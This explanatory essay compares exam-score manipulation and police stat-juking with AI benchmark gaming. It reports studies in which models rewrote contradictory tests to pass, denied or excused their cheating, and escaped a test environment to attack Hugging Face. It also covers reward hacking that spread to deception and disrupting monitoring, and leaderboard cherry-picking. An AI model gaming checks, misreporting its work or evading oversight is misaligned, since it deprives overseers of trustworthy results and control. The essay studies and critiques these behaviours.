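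Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and colleagues studied these scores in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019). In a large group of pupils, neighbouring scores should be about equally common, apart from small irregularities in how the exam converts marks into scores. The researchers found too few pupils just below the cutoffs and too many at or just above them. They estimated the smooth curve that honest marking would have produced and used it to calculate how many scores teachers had raised to reach a cutoff. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that teachers had raised about 40 percent of the scores near the cutoffs.

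From 2011 the state stopped schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and New York City soon moved the marking away from pupils' own schools. The bunching disappeared. This is unusually good evidence that the bunching came from how papers were marked, because the share of pupils who deserved exactly 65 did not suddenly fall.

The method only works around a cutoff. A teacher who added three points to every paper, or who spent the year on practice questions, would shift the whole curve without leaving a suspicious spike. To detect either practice, researchers need a second test like the one in Texas.

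The New York teachers' motives fit Simon's theory less well than their marking does. Dee and colleagues found that neither the school rating systems nor the teacher bonuses of the period caused the manipulation. Many teachers seem to have wanted to save a pupil from failing by a point or two. Simon's first claim is that people will game a number that earns them promotion, but here the reward went mostly to the pupils.

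Inflating a pupil's score raised the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points and lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. Dee and colleagues think the inflation helped weaker pupils who might otherwise have dropped out, but harmed stronger ones who moved on without properly learning the basic material.

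## What tests of AI models and leaderboards show

An AI model can juke a benchmark by scoring well without doing the task, and a developer can juke a public ranking by using its rules to make a model look better than it is. Researchers can study juking by models more directly than anyone has studied it among police officers, because they can give a model the same task many times and read a record of what it did.

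### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models programming tasks that they can pass only by cheating. In an ordinary coding benchmark, a model gets written instructions, and its program has to pass a set of automatic tests. The researchers changed the tests to conflict with the instructions, so that a correct program fails. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the program to reject 7. The researchers told models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong.

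On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5, an OpenAI model, cheated on 76 percent when one expected answer was wrong and on 54 percent when the original test was kept and a second one contradicted it. On 103 self-contained programming problems, the rates were 2.9 percent and 1 percent.

The 54 percent is probably the fairer figure for the software projects. A programmer who finds one odd test might conclude that the customer wants the odd behaviour, but nobody can read two contradictory tests that way. Even this figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 could not complete honestly, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 cheated on half of its ordinary work.

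Zhong and colleagues also had two other AI models look for the cheating. On the software projects, the better one caught at most 65 percent of it. In one case it missed, the cheating model had justified its change as "backward compatibility", which means keeping older software working. The researchers could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Investigators in Washington had the same problem with Pulliam's reclassified offences.

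### Telling models not to cheat

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published trials in which it varied the wording of a task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results.

| What METR added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to stick to the approach that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
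| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the work will help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table shows that a plain request left most of the cheating in place. Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests about twenty attempts per wording. With so few attempts, differences of 10 or 15 points could be chance, so the table does not show that asking for the intended method made things worse.

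Other experiments found larger effects. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that strict warnings cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although the rate rose for four models. In *ImpossibleBench*, changing from looser wording to the strictest cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent on self-contained problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66 to 54 percent on software projects.

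Models may cheat less when they have another way to end the task. The strictest wording in *ImpossibleBench* told models to stop and explain the faulty test. When the researchers also let models end a faulty task by handing it back to a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1, made by Anthropic, improved much less. The commanders in *The Wire* had no such option, because Burrell had promised to replace anyone who missed the target.

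Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. When the researchers asked about it, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

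### Cheating rates in late 2026

The widest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a security startup. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how often that particular model cheats.

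The tracker ran each scenario only five times, which leaves wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, but the plausible range runs from 1.2 to 7.8. The order of the leading models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between them and a model that cheats in most runs. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than juking. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The agent did free the space, so the number was accurate, like the number of drug arrests in Simon's example.

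Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, and it pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it is not fully independent of the companies it ranks.

These rates are not comparable with those from other tests. The five models AISI tested tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), but AISI used different tasks and a different method of detection. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its own figures are a measure of what its current tool detected, "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

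Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero cites a report by Cursor, a maker of programming software, that found the same pattern except among OpenAI's GPT models. He also cites the SpecBench benchmark, on which more capable models cheated less. AISI saw no clear trend and concluded that the details of a model's training matter as well as its capability.

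Differences in the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A more capable model can solve more of a fixed set of tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat, but it can also find ways to cheat that a weaker model would miss. Rogero finds more agreement that cheating methods are becoming more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the test.

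### What training reinforces

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the program can't distinguish a cheat from a solution, training makes both more likely.

A simplified example shows how quickly training can spread cheating. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a set of hard problems. It cheats in 10 attempts, all of which pass, and 99 of the 990 honest attempts (10 percent) also pass. Cheats were 1 percent of the attempts but are 9 percent of the passes. If training made the next round of attempts resemble these passes, 9 percent of them would be cheats, and so would half of the attempts in the round after that. If the problems were easy enough for 90 percent of honest attempts to pass, the share of cheats would rise only from 1 to 1.1 percent in the first round. Real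 training is more complicated, and the model's honest work may improve too, but the example shows why a weak scoring program does more harm when the problems are hard.

In *The Wire*, Prez says that juking the stats is how majors become colonels, which describes selection as well as ambition. A department that promotes whoever reports the largest falls in crime will fill its senior ranks with people who downgrade crimes, even if some of them did it out of habit or to please a sergeant rather than to get promoted. Training selects an AI model's behaviour in a similar way, and neither process requires the reward to be a motive.

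The comparison with police officers misleads when it suggests that the model must have known what it was doing. An officer who records a robbery as "larceny" knows that the label is wrong, and he usually wants something in return. Rogero describes a much simpler system, whose behaviour can be explained without any motive. Researchers trained it to spot pneumonia on chest scans, but it learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, and did much worse on scans from unfamiliar places.

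Recent language models are a harder case. During training, some OpenAI models wrote notes in which they planned to "fudge" a result, or ended their notes with "Let's hack". In another experiment that Rogero cites, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave o3 different beliefs about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. The model favoured what it believed the program would reward, and this preference grew as training went on. That looks more like the behaviour of an officer who has learned what his superiors count. But AISI often found no reasoning about the cheating in a model's notes, and it uses "cheating" without implying that the model meant to deceive.

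The difference affects the remedy because a police officer can weigh a threat to their career, whereas a penalty during training works by making some of a model's behaviour less likely. If the penalty depends on what a monitor reads in the model's notes, training can produce a model that still cheats but whose notes no longer show it. However, a developer can change the scoring program and retrain the model, and a police chief has no comparable control over a district commander.

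Models that work in teams can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as having failed review. On a new problem with nothing to copy, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent among those that had seen an empty record. People who blame a police department's culture for false crime reports describe a similar process, though seeing a colleague disciplined would probably deter an officer more than the failed-review label deterred these agents.

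### Damage beyond the score

The second half of Campbell's law is about damage to the activity that a number is supposed to monitor. Anthropic reported an example in November 2025. According to Rogero, it found that learning to reward hack made a model much more likely to misbehave in other ways, including deceiving people, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that cheating learned in training again led to more serious misbehaviour in further research Anthropic published in August 2026.

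Campbell's law partly fits this result. Developers use the score to steer training, and rewarding the score made the resulting model worse. But the harm spread to conduct that the coding scores did not measure, which goes beyond what Campbell described.

Anthropic reduced the spread by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later work has found gaps in the method. The model may have learned less from the shortcut itself than from taking it against instructions. Similarly, a police department that openly told its officers to record certain robberies as larcenies would publish the same misleading figures, but it would not be teaching them to lie.

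### Twenty-seven private variants

Developers resemble the commanders in *The Wire* more closely than models do, because they know what a high ranking is worth. Until 2025 the most influential ranking was Chatbot Arena, run by a group called LMArena. Visitors type a question, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into a rating for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents.

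*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models. The paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. The programmer Simon Willison noted that this was not the model Meta released for people to use.

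Picking the best of many scores inflates a rating even when all the versions are equally good. Each rating comes from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck, and the highest is likely to be one of the luckiest. With 27 equally good versions and errors that follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, as when a chief promotes a lucky commander, except that on a leaderboard the company being ranked chooses which result the public sees.

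Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models fell between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95 percent margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and argues that the gain disappears as new votes arrive after release. It adds that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the resulting rating as "provisional" until 2,000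 fresh votes had come in.

LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the luck. Its objection to a simulation in which Singh and colleagues found much larger gains is also right, since the result depends on how much variation they assumed. (They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.) But the overlapping margins do not answer the criticism of private testing, which exploits that kind of noise. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point difference means winning about 51.6 percent of votes instead of half. Few users would notice, but it can move a model up several places where ratings are close together. The fresh votes also arrive after the launch, when the ranking has already had much of its publicity.

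Private versions can also differ in quality, in which case choosing the best is ordinary product development. LMArena makes this point, and Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. It is unclear whether a version that pleases the site's voters is better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the site, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Texas pupils' results on their two tests showed a similar pattern. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model, so the experiment does not show what would happen with human voters. Singh and several of the colleagues work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

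### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts almost every complaint about benchmarks, including the one based on Goodhart's law. He argues that benchmarks have worked anyway, because their rankings of models have held up even though the scores have not.

Hardt's best evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers competed over for nearly a decade. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how his group built ImageNot, a collection of the same size but as different as possible in other ways, and trained the leading ImageNet designs on it from scratch. The ranking came out exactly the same, and each design's improvement over earlier ones also carried over. By the usual reasoning, the competition should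 have produced models that were good at ImageNet and little else. ImageNot provides an independent check, as death records and insurance claims did for crime in New York, and the results are strong evidence against Simon's claim that the progress is never real.

A ranking can stay accurate despite inflated scores if the inflation is similar for every model, just as a crime trend stays accurate when officers downgrade the same share of robberies every year. Hardt doubts that this still holds for language models, because they train on huge amounts of internet text and one may have trained on far more material resembling the test than another. He proposes giving every model the same practice material before the test. He also warns that benchmarks that combine many tasks are unstable, because adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

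Cheating during the test can also distort rankings, and equal preparation would not prevent it. Suppose one model solves 50 percent of the tasks and never cheats, while another solves 40 percent and passes a quarter of the rest by cheating. The second scores 55 percent and ranks higher. Kouremetis found that when the 22 models were not warned against cheating, they passed 41.5 percent of the cybersecurity tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. Cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold.
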